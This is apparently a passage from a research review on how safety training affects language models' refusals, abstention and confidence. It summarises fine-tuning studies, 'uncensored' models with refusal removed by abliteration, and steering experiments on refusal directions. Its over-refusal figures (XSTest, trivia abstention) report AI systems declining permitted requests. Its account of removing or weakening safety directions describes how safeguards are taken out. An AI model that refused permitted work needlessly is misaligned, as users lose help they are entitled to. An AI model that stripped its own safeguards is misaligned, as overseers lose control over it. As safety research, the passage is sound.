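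Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can also change a model's confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, questions about a passage of text, or school mathematics, and tested how well twelve measures of confidence ranked outputs from worst to best. The paper calls this calibration, but it is discrimination. Across 216 combinations of model, task and measure, the ranking got worse in 112 and better in 104, with 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements statistically significant. If a model's confidence becomes less informative after training on refusals, training on translation could easily have had the same effect.

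Ordinary training may also make models admit ignorance less often. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that correctly say they lack some information but, after conventional fine-tuning on a separate set of facts, confidently make up answers to the same kind of question. If a researcher compared a safety-trained model with one fine-tuned this way, the safety-trained model might seem hesitant only because the other had become overconfident.

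A fair test needs a control copy of the model, trained in the same way and for as long on carefully chosen neutral data.

### Experiments that varied safety data but measured other things

Several teams have trained suitable pairs of models for other purposes. *FalseReject* introduced a training set of about 15,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, with replies that distinguish each prompt's safe reading from its unsafe one. The team fine-tuned base models on ordinary data, alone or with about 10% of this safety data mixed in. When the ordinary data consisted of reasoning problems, adding the safety data raised the share of harmful AdvBench requests that Llama-3 8B handled safely from 17% to 100%. Its MMLU score went from 66.60 to 66.67, and its GSM8K score from 81.35 to 82.54.

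Safety data can greatly change how a model responds to harmful requests while barely affecting its general accuracy, at least when there is nine times as much ordinary data. The accuracy scores don't measure the model's confidence.

Two other studies come close but don't isolate the effect of safety training. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compared models trained with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. The 0% model was trained on 60,000 general examples and the 15% model on about 30,000, so the two also differed in how much ordinary training they had. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, made a controlled comparison of two styles of safety training, one based on refusals and the other on giving as much help as is safe. Both models had safety training, so the comparison can't show what happens without it.

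Safety data also mixes different kinds of requests. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, and then repeated the training with one part of the data left out. Without the harmful requests, the agent lost most of its caution. Without the harmless ones, it refused more harmless tasks, and its score on them fell from 64.2% to about 35%. Two developers who both say they added safety data may therefore have changed their models' willingness to answer in quite different ways.

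### Trivia questions after safety tuning

The best available figures on unrelated questions are in an appendix to the paper by Son and colleagues. They were studying the internal mechanisms of refusal and needed models that would decline both harmful and unanswerable questions. They fine-tuned each of three finished assistants in several ways and tested all the versions. One version of each assistant was fine-tuned only for safety, based on FalseReject. GPT-5 sorted the models' replies to TriviaQA questions into correct, wrong and refused.

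| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety-tuned | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety-tuned | 39.5% | 20.6% | 40.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, safety-tuned | 45.5% | 12.6% | 41.9% | 78.3% |

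Refusals rose by about 15 percentage points in Llama and Qwen and by 30 in Gemma. The last column gives each model's accuracy on the questions it answered (correct answers divided by correct plus wrong answers), which helps show whether the added refusals were useful. If the added refusals were random, this accuracy would stay the same.

Gemma's result is close to chance. About 22% of its original answers were wrong, and wrong answers made up about 24% of those that disappeared. Qwen did better than chance, losing 9.7 points of wrong answers and 5.8 points of correct ones. Llama did much worse, losing 14.6 points of correct answers and only 0.6 points of wrong ones. These figures are totals, and individual answers may have moved in other ways. For example, some of Llama's correct answers may have become wrong while some of its wrong ones became refusals.

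The pattern was similar on Natural Questions, a harder set based on real search queries. Refusals rose from 31% to 58% in Llama, from 35% to 55% in Qwen and from 40% to 53% in Gemma. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 20.1% to 32.5% in Qwen but fell by 2.6 points in Llama and 4.1 points in Gemma.

Son and colleagues also trained a version of each model to admit ignorance, using CRaFT, a method from *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024). These versions refused 37% to 45% of the TriviaQA questions, about as many as the safety-tuned ones. But their accuracy on the questions they attempted was 85.5% for Llama, 79.9% for Qwen and 85.2% for Gemma. This training made the models decline mostly questions they would have got wrong, while the safety-tuned models were much less selective.

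After safety tuning, all three models declined many more questions about ordinary facts. A developer could easily miss this, because the models also refused fewer of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the usual test for excess caution. Safety tuning cut those refusals from 26.4% to 12.4% in Llama, from 35.3% to 20.4% in Qwen and from 82.8% to 79.6% in Gemma.

### The order of training

Son and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. These are the shares of TriviaQA questions that each version refused:

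| Further training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.5% | 12.2% |
| Safety only | 32.3% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Admitting ignorance only | 39.7% | 45.2% | 37.5% |
| Admitting ignorance, then safety | 30.5% | 43.6% | 23.7% |
| Safety, then admitting ignorance | 49.5% | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Both kinds mixed together | 47.9% | 41.1% | 41.0% |

Safety training raised refusals in the original assistants, but in models that had just learned to admit ignorance, it lowered them by 9 points for Llama, 2 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. The size and direction of its effect on abstention therefore depend on what the model has already learned.

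The final models also refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts when safety training came first (66% to 84%) than when it came last (15% to 32%). Llama's MMLU score was 46.6 with safety training first and 61.8 with it last. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers of all kinds if it comes before the model has learned to refuse selectively.

Another possibility is that the last round of training has the strongest effect. FalseReject's examples answer alarming-looking prompts, so training on them last could undo some of the refusals that CRaFT had taught. This fits Llama's results well, because it refused about 31% of the questions when safety training came last, with or without CRaFT before it. It doesn't fit Gemma's, because its refusal rates in those two cases differed by 18 percentage points. Whatever the reason, a study that adds safety training to a finished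 assistant may get a different answer from one that adds it earlier, as developers often do.

### What else could explain the extra refusals

Son and colleagues didn't train a version of the model on neutral data, so nobody knows how many refusals the same amount of training on cooking questions, for example, would have added. Comparison with CRaFT shows that the content of the training affects which questions a model declines, but it can't replace a neutral control.

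Some of the models also lost general ability. Safety tuning lowered MMLU scores from 62.9 to 57.4 in Llama and from 71.2 to 56.7 in Gemma, and Llama's GSM8K score fell from 65.5 to 50.3. This loss can't fully explain the rise in refusals, although a model that has lost factual knowledge should decline more questions. Qwen lost only 1.5 points on MMLU and gained 8.5 on GSM8K, but its refusals on TriviaQA rose by 15.5 points.

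The loss of ability can be much larger. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on only 1,000 safety examples, with no other data. When the examples were short, direct refusals, the model's average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the model had scored before it was trained to reason at length. When the examples included long written reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%.

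The direct refusals all came with the same brief reasoning, so the training may mainly have taught the model to stop thinking early. The experiment had no neutral control with equally brief reasoning to test this. A second model lost only 1 point on a science exam after training on the longer examples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a closely related model had written those examples. The length and source of the text may therefore matter more than its subject. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning ability stayed stable across every amount of safety data tested, and that about 1,000 examples were enough for strong safety.

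A drop in accuracy after safety training could easily be mistaken for a change in expressed confidence. Suppose a model's average confidence is 65% before and after safety training, but its accuracy falls from 63% to 32%. It is now 33 points overconfident on average, though its average confidence hasn't changed. Studies of safety training need to report accuracy and confidence separately, as well as the gap between them.

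The safety data was also unusual because FalseReject's replies avoid outright refusal. They acknowledge that a question could have a safe and an unsafe meaning, answer the safe one in detail, warn about the other, and end with a reminder to be careful. Models trained on these examples are very unlikely to have learned a stock refusal, the main mechanism in the first view, but they may have learned to look for possible harm in any question. Ordinary refusal data might have a larger or smaller effect on trivia.

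It is also unclear what counted as a refusal. The original Llama and Qwen models refused far more of the harmless XSTest prompts in these tests than Al Hasan and Biswas found for models of the same families and sizes, so the prompts or the judging must have differed substantially. Because Son and colleagues used one procedure throughout, their comparisons are more reliable than the refusal rates themselves. But if the judge tended to count guarded answers as refusals, part of the rise in refusals could be a change of tone. The figures also don't separate admissions of ignorance from safety refusals.

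### Taking refusal away from a finished model

The reverse experiment starts with a safety-trained assistant and removes its tendency to refuse. Third parties publish "uncensored" versions of many open models. These versions should differ from the originals only in their tendency to refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two of them, both made by the same developer, with the official models. One was from Google's Gemma 4 family and the other from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

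Each model played the research director of an investment fund and used analysts' briefs and a debate to decide whether a share price would rise or fall over the coming week. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision, for a total of 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all. The official models never refused, so any difference between versions is a side effect on a task unrelated to harm. Whether a share price rises or falls over a week is close to a coin flip, and no version showed any skill at predicting it, so a well-calibrated model would have put its confidence near 50%.

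For each decision, the model had to state its confidence as a number and write a "confession", a sentence arguing against its own choice. Fafuła counted direct markers of uncertainty in the confessions, such as words for risk or doubt, and concessive words, such as "although" and "despite".

| Words per 100 words of confession | Gemma, official | Gemma, refusal removed | Qwen, official | Qwen, refusal removed |
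|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words | 3.68 | 2.73 | 3.46 | 1.29 |
| Concessive words | 0.79 | 2.18 | 1.29 | 2.28 |
| Both | 4.47 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 3.57 |

The rate of uncertainty words per 100 words fell by about a quarter in Gemma and almost two thirds in Qwen. The confessions also grew longer, by 4 words in Gemma and 7 in Qwen, which by itself lowers the rate. But the number of uncertainty words per confession also fell in Gemma, unless its original confessions averaged less than about 12 words. The result depends on the word list, because the total rose in Gemma when concessive words were included.

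Stated confidence fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points in Gemma and rose by 10.9 points in Qwen. In Gemma, the share of decisions with confidence of 60% or less grew from 16% to 30%. Almost all of Qwen's figures were already above 60%, so the rise widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The spread of repeated answers differed even less between the models, since all five attempts agreed on 91% to 95% of decisions in every version. This much agreement is itself a sign of overconfidence when the decisions are close to coin flips.

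Fafuła registered three hypotheses before collecting the data, and only the first was confirmed. It was that the modified models would bet on rising prices more often, and they did, by 12.2 points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. The second was that they would rarely report confidence of 45% or below compared with the original models, but it failed because hardly any decision in any version had confidence that low. The third was that they would use fewer words of doubt. They did, but Fafuła settled the word list after the run instead of before it, as planned, and therefore treats that result as exploratory. The changes in average confidence are also exploratory.

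If removing refusal simply reversed safety training, these results would suggest that safety training adds words of doubt, in line with the first view, but has no consistent effect on stated confidence. Assuming such a reversal is a big step, because safety training may have changed much that the modification left in place, and the modification may have damaged something unrelated to safety. Fafuła didn't compare the modification with an unrelated change of similar size, which would have helped to separate the effects of removing refusal from such damage. The study also covers only one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role.

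Small technical differences can produce false results in studies like this. The modified Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed this, discarded all of that model's decisions and collected them again. An earlier pilot suggested that removing refusal eliminated low-confidence decisions, but its two models had also been compressed differently, and the result did not hold in a comparison without that difference.

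### Mixed preference data and helpful-only models

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models themselves, so they knew what went into each. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" collection, first for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then for either PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or DPO. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly because of the supervised fine-tuning.

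Because the data mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, the experiment can't show which of them was responsible. It also measured accuracy, not confidence. Still, one of its other tests counts somewhat against the idea that such training makes models hesitant in general. The team asked the models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about social groups and sorted the replies into yes, no, and neutral or uncertain. The share of "yes" replies rose from below 40% to above 80%. Li and colleagues think the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users. The collection has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts, so repeating the experiment with each part alone would be a simple way to separate their effects.

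Some developers train "helpful-only" versions of their assistants for internal research, which gives them nearly the right pair of models for this comparison. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The company filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model with a reward for answering every query. The researchers compared it with the ordinary GPT-4o to see whether safety training changes how learning to give bad advice in one field affects a model's general behaviour. Safety training made no meaningful difference in supervised fine-tuning.

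Nobody appears to have published a comparison of calibration between a helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart. Developers may well have made one privately, since it would take little more than running both models on a few thousand trivia questions. The test would be imperfect because rewarding a model for answering everything might also teach it to guess at facts it doesn't know. Wang and colleagues also mention that their helpful-only version of another model, o3-mini, still refused in some areas. If the helpful-only model were more confident on trivia, the cause could be either that safety training had lowered the ordinary model's confidence or that the extra reward had raised the helpful-only model's.

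### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better test would begin with a base model and teach it to follow instructions without any safety examples. The researchers would then make four versions of this model. Two would get harmlessness data and two would get neutral data, and within each pair one would learn by supervised fine-tuning and the other by preference training. Nothing else would differ. The views make different predictions about unrelated questions:

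| View | Harmlessness data compared with neutral data | Preference training compared with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training makes models hesitant | More abstention and hedging, lower confidence | No clear prediction |
| Preference training makes models overconfident | Little difference | Higher confidence relative to accuracy, with either kind of data |
| Only the report changes | AUROC stays the same | AUROC stays the same |

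The third view is about whether the distortion destroys information, so it could be true alongside either of the other two. To test it, the researchers would also fit a correction, such as a single temperature, on some questions and check whether it works on different ones.

The harmlessness dataset can be small. Lu and colleagues note that when refusals make up about 5% of the fine-tuning data, models often respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. The rest of the data would be identical in every version. In the preference stage, each harmlessness pair would contrast a refusal with a harmful reply, and each neutral pair would contrast a good answer with a poor one on an everyday subject.

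The neutral examples are harder to choose. They should match the safety examples in number and length, and they shouldn't teach new facts, which might make the model more willing to guess. They also shouldn't be harmless copies of the harmful requests, because Xue and colleagues found that such prompts reduce refusals. A second neutral set could teach the model one short stock reply to one type of harmless request, such as saying it has no jokes today. If that also made the model decline trivia questions, the cause would be the habit of giving a stock reply rather than anything to do with harm.

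The researchers should measure all five channels of expressed uncertainty, in separate runs where possible. They should also count admissions of ignorance separately from safety refusals, and decide in advance whether the prompt will allow the model to abstain. CRaFT's test prompt for TriviaQA includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer. Without that instruction, the model would probably abstain less often.

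The number of questions depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose the neutral version abstains on 17% of questions, about the rate at which the original Llama refused in the tests by Son and colleagues, and the harmlessness version on 20%. A rise of 3 points is what Liu, Wang and colleagues saw between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on answerable questions. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of questions for each version is

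$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.141 + 0.160)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two abstention rates. An effect as large as the one in Llama, from 17% to 32%, would need only about 125. To find out whether harmlessness data has a different effect in preference training than in supervised fine-tuning, the researchers would have to compare two differences, and a 3-point gap between them would take about twice as many questions, or 5,200 per version.

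The formula treats the two sets of questions as independent. If both versions are given the same questions and mostly decline the same ones, fewer questions are needed. For example, about 600 would be enough if 5% of questions changed from answered to declined and 2% changed the other way.

Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because they use different random seeds, which affect things like the order of the examples. This variation could be large, judging by Kim and Kim's comparison of different forms of refusal. Llama's MMLU score was lowest, at 46.5, when the training replies contained only reasons, and 52.3 when they also contained a refusal sentence. In Mistral, the version trained on reasons alone scored highest, at 50.9, against 46.6 with the refusal sentence. There is no obvious reason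 for the effect to reverse, so chance may explain much of it. Results also depend on when training stops. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the ranking score fell by as much as 0.29 between consecutive passes through the data, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

If abstention rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, and the effect to detect is $d$, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

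$$k = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times s^2}{d^2}$$

If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points and the effect is 3 points, the experiment needs seven runs per version, or 28 in total, however many questions each model answers. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the formula gives only two runs per version, but two are too few to show how much the runs vary. The researchers would do better to train three or four of each version first, measure the variation, and then decide how many more they need.

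## Whether safety refusals and admissions of ignorance share internal machinery

Son and colleagues found that tuning three assistants only for safety raised the share of trivia questions they declined by 15 to 30 percentage points. This would make sense if a model used the same internal machinery to refuse a lock-picking request and to admit that it doesn't know who wrote an obscure novel. Training that strengthened this machinery for harmful requests would then make the model abstain more often on ordinary questions too. If the two behaviours use separate machinery, the extra abstention needs another explanation, such as lost knowledge.

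### How researchers find a direction and test it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, its internal state at each token is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3 8B). Researchers can treat this list as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and measure which way the point moves when the model is about to refuse.

The usual method is a subtraction. Researchers run the model on prompts that it should decline and on comparable prompts that it should answer. They typically record the state at the end of each prompt, just before the reply begins, and compare the averages:

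$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{q \in D^+} h(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{q \in D^-} h(q)$$

Here $h(q)$ is the state for prompt $q$, $D^+$ is the set of prompts to decline, $D^-$ is the set to answer, and $r$ is the activation direction. Because $r$ captures every average difference between the two sets, it partly represents length or crime if the prompts in $D^+$ are also longer or mention more crime. Researchers therefore try to match the two sets on such features.

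The subtraction shows only that refusal correlates with a certain shift in the state. To test whether the shift causes refusal, researchers add some amount of $r$ to the state while the model is running, a method called activation steering. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed such a direction for safety refusals, and adding it made chat models refuse harmless instructions. A good test also includes a random direction of the same size, since any large disturbance might disrupt a reply.

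Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning perpendicular. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. For Qwen3-4B, whose states have 2,560 numbers, Itai and colleagues found that random directions had cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 with their abstention directions. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, although the two directions still mostly differ.

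### A shared direction in closely matched questions

Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts: an unanswerable question, an improper request on the same topic, and an answerable variant of each. They started with 600 candidate pairs and kept only the sets in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the variants. The six models were three ordinary assistants and a version of each trained first to admit ignorance and then for safety.

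The team computed one direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and another for safety refusals. The cosine between them peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, at a layer between a quarter and halfway through the network. The team also calls the shared part dominant, citing each direction's component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them, but those figures follow from the cosine and add no evidence. Even two perpendicular directions, which share nothing, would each have a component of 0.71 along the line halfway between them.

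Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal state, provide more informative evidence. The team trained one probe to tell the unanswerable questions from their answerable variants and another to do the same for the improper requests, then tested each probe on both kinds of prompt. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge prompts | Accuracy on safety prompts |
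|---|---|---|
| Knowledge prompts | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety prompts | 80–86% | 82–86% |

The safety probe worked about as well on questions about things that don't exist as on improper requests, but the knowledge probe barely worked on improper requests. The knowledge probe may have relied on a specific cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that doesn't help with requests involving real people.

We would expect this asymmetry if safety training could affect abstention. But the safety probe also placed most of the answerable questions on the correct side, so a shared mechanism doesn't by itself make a model decline questions it can answer. Training would also have to shift the boundary or push ordinary questions across it.

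Son and colleagues propose that machinery common to safety and knowledge refusals first triggers the refusal, and that the reason for it is determined later. In their measurements, the part of the model's internal state specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the network, and the two kinds of refusal separated only in the last layers. They also examined which words each direction makes more likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the directions for the two kinds of refusal separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

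The order of events is less certain than this account suggests. A model probably has to detect that a name is unfamiliar before it can decline a question about a nonexistent person, and an unfamiliar name is already a specific kind of reason to decline. The asymmetry between the probes also appeared from the early layers. The model may detect its reason much earlier and put it into words in the last layers. The team also measured the late separation without adjusting for the size of the internal states, which usually grows from layer to layer.

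The prompts are also a problem, because most of the 20 topics are sensitive, such as stalking, forged documents and malware. A request to track down someone who doesn't exist might draw a safety refusal as well as an admission of ignorance, and the check on the models' behaviour required only that they refuse. Some of the alignment could therefore come from safety refusals on both sides of the comparison.

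### Directions for other kinds of abstention

Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests, using 64 matched pairs for each. When they added these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, the model abstained more often on ambiguous questions and questions about invented things. In all three categories, it also declined more prompts it should have answered. Random directions had no clear effect.

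The ambiguity direction affected abstention on questions about invented things but not safety refusals. The knowledge and safety directions each affected both of the other categories. For example, when asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model at first failed to recall any such character. When the researchers weakened the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. So changing a direction computed only from harmful and harmless requests can affect whether a model admits ignorance about a film, even though the cosine between the safety and knowledge directions was only 0.19.

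Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction behind several kinds of abstention. They computed separate directions for questions whose answer is missing from an accompanying text, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises, then found the direction that best fits all three. This shared direction accounted for 55% to 67% of the three directions' combined squared length, compared with 33% if the three had been perpendicular, so these kinds of abstention have a good deal in common.

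The team then added this direction while asking three models TriviaQA questions that it had not used to compute the direction. The models abstained on 88% to 93% of the questions they had previously answered. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 replied that there was "no record" of any such person instead of naming Cleopatra. When the team added a safety direction of the same strength, it replied, "I can't provide information on that."

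This difference in wording was consistent. Under the abstention direction, 87% to 96% of replies gave reasons to do with knowledge, while 96% to 100% of replies under the safety direction gave reasons to do with safety. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, depending on the model. Changes along the abstention direction also affected how reliably the models refused harmful requests, so the two behaviours are linked even though their directions differ.

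The abstention direction may not represent doubt about facts. It also made models hold back on open-ended conversational prompts, which suggests a more general tendency to withhold answers. Some of the abstentions were also only partial. On the three benchmarks used to compute the direction, Llama gave no answer in 97% of replies and Gemma in 83%, but Qwen in only 28%. In another 60% of replies, Qwen expressed doubt or rejected the premise and then answered anyway.

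A wider range of refusals shows the same mixture of shared and separate parts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks a text model can't perform. None of the groups isolates a lack of factual knowledge, but several consist of requests the model can't fulfill rather than ones it shouldn't. The cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero.

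Adding almost any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The researchers chose test prompts so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Whichever direction they added, Gemma then refused at least 92% of both. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm or the law. When the researchers broke the internal states down into smaller features, they found a core set that many kinds of refusal share and other features specific to one or a few kinds.

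These results support a common mechanism for withholding answers, but they may exaggerate how similar the directions are. When a model refuses nearly every prompt, a test can't show whether one direction is better than another at identifying the prompts that deserve a refusal. The models also still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in the groups unrelated to safety after the safety direction was removed, so those refusals must partly depend on something else.

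### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Contrary to Son and colleagues, Aaliyan concludes in *Two Refusals or One?* that safety refusals and abstention don't depend on the same dominant direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the safety and abstention directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 across layers, and it never exceeded 0.18. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention showed no statistically significant change, going from 82% to 88%.

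Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing the abstention direction had only a weak effect on abstention, even though a probe could detect abstention perfectly from the model's internal state. Abstention may therefore depend on several directions, in which case it could persist after any one of them was removed, including one it shares with safety refusal.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied abstention in more detail by tracing which internal features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to give particular replies. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active.

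When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the default, and the model answered "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it reply as if it were unsure. Ferrando (2024) had already found directions that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and steering along them could make the model decline questions about well-known athletes or films.

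The default can also fail. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His familiar name partly suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though the model didn't have the correct answer. A model can therefore be confidently wrong about people who appear often in its training data.

The team traced safety refusals separately and found that features for particular dangers feed into more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance therefore have different triggers, although Claude often begins both with an apology. These findings could fit Son and colleagues' account if the two paths join before the reply begins, or Aaliyan's if the paths share little besides the apology.

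In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a notable overlap between the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that support hallucination and those that support refusal in Llama 3 8B. They switched off one head at a time and measured how the probabilities of a true and a false answer changed. If the false answer lost more probability, they classed the head as supporting hallucination. They identified the refusal heads with a similar test on harmful requests. Edits that made the model more truthful also weakened its safety refusals.

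But hallucination is close to the opposite of abstention, so a head that makes false answers more likely doesn't necessarily help the model abstain. If safety training strengthened the overlapping heads, the model might give more false answers to trivia questions rather than abstain more often. The overlap suggests that changes to safety behaviour can affect factual answers, but it is only weak evidence that they make a model more hesitant.

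### Why the measurements disagree

| Study | Questions that call for abstention | How the harmful and harmless prompts compare | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Things that don't exist, mostly on sensitive topics | Same topic and similar wording | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problems, false premises | From separate datasets | 0.25 to 0.68 |
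| Itai and colleagues | Invented names | Same sentence pattern, different topic | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Facts beyond the model's knowledge | Contrasting pairs | −0.04 to 0.18 |

Differences between the models tested don't fully explain the gap between the studies' results. Lim's team and Aaliyan both tested Llama 3.1 8B, and the lowest cosine Lim's team found in any model is higher than the highest Aaliyan found in Llama.

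The choice of prompts could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose the safety and knowledge directions each consist of the same shared part and a part of their own, all perpendicular to one another. If each separate part is $k$ times as long as the shared part, the cosine between the two directions is

$$\cos = \frac{1}{1 + k^2}$$

The cosine is 0.8 when the separate parts are half as long as the shared part, and 0.2 when they are twice as long. The same shared mechanism could therefore produce a result like that of Son and colleagues or like that of Itai and colleagues.

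A difference in topic between paired prompts makes the separate parts longer. Itai and colleagues paired a lock-picking tutorial with one on drafting a meal plan, so their safety direction probably includes some of that difference in topic. Son and colleagues kept the topic the same, which removes most of this effect. But their sensitive topics may have added a safety component to the knowledge direction, which would make the cosine too high.

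In causal tests, Itai and colleagues also found that directions derived from matched pairs had consistently larger steering effects than those from unmatched datasets, presumably because less of each direction represented irrelevant differences.

The choice of layer also matters. Son and colleagues report the layer where the cosine was highest, while Itai and colleagues compare directions from the layers where steering worked best. But layer choice can't explain Aaliyan's low figures for Llama, which cover every layer. Computing directions from all of these prompt sets in one model, at the same layers, would allow a more useful comparison.

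Even if researchers agreed on the cosine similarity between the refusal and ignorance directions, that wouldn't settle whether the two share a mechanism. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found several independent directions that control refusal, and showed that perpendicular directions can still interact when researchers intervene on them. Suppose one direction signals danger, a perpendicular one signals an unfamiliar name, and a unit in a later layer triggers an apology whenever the sum of the two signals exceeds a threshold. Both would act through the same unit, so raising either one would leave the model closer to refusing for the other reason.

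A high cosine can also mislead. Researchers usually record the state just before the reply begins, as the network computes the first word. If both kinds of refusal start with "I'm sorry", the shared direction might represent little more than that phrase. This probably doesn't fully explain Son and colleagues' result, because their cosines peaked in the first half of the network.

The causal results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments test different things. Aaliyan removed the safety direction, setting the state's component along it to zero, to test whether abstention needs that direction. Itai and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount along the direction, which can push the state well past zero the opposite way. This tests whether a strong push can override abstention. A model could keep abstaining after the removal but stop after the subtraction.

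Most plausibly, language models detect danger and ignorance separately but use partly shared machinery to withhold an answer. The studies make two completely separate mechanisms unlikely, because steering for one kind of refusal often affects the other. A single mechanism is also hard to defend, because the triggers differ and abstention can persist after the main safety direction is removed. How much machinery is shared probably varies between models.

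### Why steering does not show what training does

Steering directly changes the internal state of a trained model, often by more than an ordinary prompt would. At the strongest setting Itai and colleagues tried, more than 10% of Qwen's replies broke down, for example into repeated words. The Anthropic researchers also needed changes much larger than the features' natural activity to get interesting effects. Such experiments show that moving a model along a direction can cause abstention, but they don't show that safety training moves the model along that direction.

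Training on harmful requests could improve the detector for danger without changing the shared machinery, in which case it would not affect a trivia question about tungsten. Alternatively, training could make the shared machinery easier to trigger, which would affect every question. Steering bypasses the detectors and acts directly on the internal state, so it will tend to produce general refusal whichever change training makes.

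The two possibilities predict different patterns of abstention. If training tripled the odds of declining on every question, a 1% rate of declining would rise to about 3%, and a 20% rate would rise to about 43%. Most of the added abstentions would fall on questions where the model was already uncertain. If its uncertainty tracked its errors reasonably well, it would lose a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

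Qwen's trivia results after safety tuning fit that pattern fairly well, but Llama's do not, because most of the answers it lost were correct. Llama may have had a poor internal signal of doubt, or its loss of general ability may have contributed.

In the six models that Son and colleagues analysed, tuning for both kinds of refusal lowered the peak cosine from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen, and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma. So the extra training didn't create the alignment, and may have separated the two kinds of refusal slightly. But the original assistants had already been through their developers' safety training, so this doesn't show where the alignment came from. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work which found that base models also refuse some requests, and suggest that post-training amplifies machinery that already exists.

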